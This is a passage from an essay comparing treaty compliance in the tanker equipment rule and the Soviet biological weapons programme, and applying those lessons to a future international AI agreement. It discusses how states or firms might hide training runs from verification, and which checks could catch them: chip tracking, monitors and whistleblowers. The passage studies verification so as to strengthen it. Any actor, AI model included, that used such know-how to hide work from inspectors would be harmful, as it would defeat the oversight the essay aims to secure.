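In 1978 governments adopted a new rule requiring new tankers above a certain size to have separate tanks for seawater, so that it never touched the oil. These tanks were expensive and took up space that could have held cargo, yet compliance was almost perfect. An inspector could check the tanks in any port. Governments could also bar a ship without the right certificate or detain it, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. An operator who wanted to violate the rule also needed the cooperation of shipbuilders,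 insurers and the private societies that certify ships, and they gained nothing from a violation.

Mitchell's study supports the idea that a well-designed rule can produce compliance even when complying is expensive. Downs and colleagues point out that the design worked largely because it made a severe penalty practical. Both explanations fit the expected-penalty model, because the new rule raised p and F. Owners did not need a sense of duty or concern for their reputation to comply. They also did not have to worry that complying would put them at a disadvantage, because they could see that their competitors' ships had the same tanks.

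The treaty also bound states only indirectly. Governments with long coastlines wanted cleaner seas. One willing port state could detain another country's ship without that country's help, but no port state has that power over a foreign army's laboratory.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were among the first countries to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders began greatly expanding their biological weapons programme at about the time they signed. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague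 and smallpox.

President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks. Many Soviet officials thought this was a trick. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager, later wrote that he had thought so too until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so the Soviets could not use it to discover earlier that the United States was complying. It therefore could not deter cheating or calm the fear that encouraged it.

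Fear was probably not the only motive. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had urged the government to use genetic engineering in weapons, and this brought money to a field that had suffered badly under Stalin. Scientists can therefore press for violations as well as expose them.

Soviet leaders cared about their reputation, but this led them to hide their biological weapons programme instead of stopping it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists could not establish the cause until the 1990s, when a team mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

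The first senior scientist to reveal the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after Biopreparat began. Suppose that 1,000 people had known its real purpose, and that each had the same independent chance of defecting with the secret every year. That chance would have to be about one in 22,000 to give even odds of 15 years without such a defection, compared with the one in 100 used in the examples for firms. Workers risked prison if they talked, could seldom travel abroad and had no free press to talk to. Many were probably also convinced that the Americans were doing the same.

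Even with Pasechnik's evidence, the British and American governments did not openly punish the Soviet Union. They raised the evidence privately because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who was then making other agreements with them. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

### A treaty when the stakes are decisive

Most enforcement between states depends on the threat of losing future benefits. Suppose an AI agreement is worth B a year to each of two states, and each values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit today. If cheating ends the agreement for good, the cheater loses 0.9B next year, 0.81B the year after, and so on, for a total of 9B in today's terms. It will comply as long as it would gain less than 9B by cheating.

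Now suppose that cheating has a 50% chance of giving the state such a large lead in AI that it no longer needs the agreement. Its expected loss falls to 4.5B, while its expected gain rises. If it were certain of such a lead, the threat to end the agreement would not deter it at all. Concern for its reputation would not deter it either, because a state that expects to dominate its rivals has little need of their trust. A large enough prize also outweighs a fixed sense of duty, as in the race between companies.

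Legal routine may carry over to states a little better, though it is more likely to change how a state acts than whether it acts. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, State Department lawyers argued that force would be lawful only if the Organization of American States approved it. Chayes and Chayes think this advice was one reason President Kennedy began with a naval blockade instead of an air strike. An official who insists on a legal review could similarly delay a secret training run and give other officials time to object.

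Detection remains useful if it comes before the cheater gains a lead. The tanker case suggests writing rules about things that inspectors can count. Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings and a great deal of electricity. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check an AI agreement, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. They caution that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

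A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would limit the computing power used in training, have inspectors track chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The chip limits resemble the rules on tankers' tanks, but the research ban is more like the Biological Weapons Convention. A few researchers can work on a better training method in an ordinary office, and that method would let a state do more with the chips it is allowed. The treaty would therefore depend most on duty and insiders where inspections are weakest.

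*Superintelligence Strategy*, also from 2025, puts more weight on threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in it that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain control through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter them all from trying. Such a threat avoids the problem of punishing a state that has already won. But it works only if each government can tell how far along the others are, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a state that was complying.

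Some governments would breach a treaty on AI despite trying to comply. The treaty would bind governments but mainly restrain companies, so each government would need laws, inspectors and technical staff to make companies obey. Even well-equipped governments can fail at this. Iraq bought technology for its nuclear weapons programme from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite both countries' export controls. If a company hid a training run from its own government, a foreign rival might reasonably suspect that the government had approved it.

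### Open and closed political systems

More people can expose a violation in an open country, because journalists, legislators and employees have some protection if they speak, and a newly elected government may publish what its predecessor did. In a closed country, the same people can go to prison for speaking, and leaders can stay in power for decades. Other things being equal, rivals would therefore trust a promise from an open state more readily.

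This difference complicates agreements between open and closed states. The open state may fear that its rival will cheat unseen while it complies. The closed state may not believe that the open one is as transparent as it looks, just as Soviet officials did not believe Nixon. Inspections can ease both concerns, but a closed state has more secrets to lose by admitting inspectors.

Openness also doesn't guarantee restraint. The Pentagon kept its rules for missile-defence tests secret, and a democratic legislature voted to break UN sanctions. Simmons found that the rule of law, but not democracy, predicted compliance, which suggests looking at whether a government obeys its own courts as well as whether it holds elections. But that finding comes from a treaty on payments, and governments may treat their courts quite differently when they think national survival is at stake.

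### When a government wants its firms to cheat

Most of the motives in the earlier sections depend on the state wanting firms to comply. If the state itself wants a firm to break a treaty, the expected penalty for doing so may fall to zero. The firm may even be punished for complying, for example by losing government contracts. Its compliance department will tell it to follow domestic law, and patriotism may make the violation seem like a duty. An employee who reports the violation abroad would be revealing a state secret.

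A government can also use firms to get around a treaty without openly breaking it. The international trade agreement of the time banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration persuaded Japanese steelmakers to limit their sales to the United States "voluntarily". No government had imposed a quota, though the companies had reason to expect one if they refused. Similarly, a government that had promised not to train a powerful model could encourage a private company to train one and deny responsibility. Soviet leaders had a similar disguise in Biopreparat, whose official purpose was to make medicines.

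A treaty could make this harder by letting international inspectors visit companies directly and by requiring every member to protect people who report to the inspectors. Such protection would matter most in the countries least likely to provide it, so it might also need to include asylum abroad.

Firms could still have their own reasons to resist. Leading AI developers sell to customers in many countries and employ many foreigners, and both groups might leave a company that helped its government cheat. Some staff at Google and OpenAI have opposed military demands. But a government can replace lost sales with its own orders and restrict secret work to citizens it trusts.

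Suppliers in other countries may be harder for a state to control. Tanker owners could not easily evade the equipment rule because they depended on shipyards and insurers that gained nothing from a violation. AI developers depend on a few companies for advanced chips and the machines that make them, including TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. If these companies' governments joined the agreement, those governments could block supplies to a state that would not account for its chips. That would give them some power even over a government determined to cheat, at least until it could make the chips itself.
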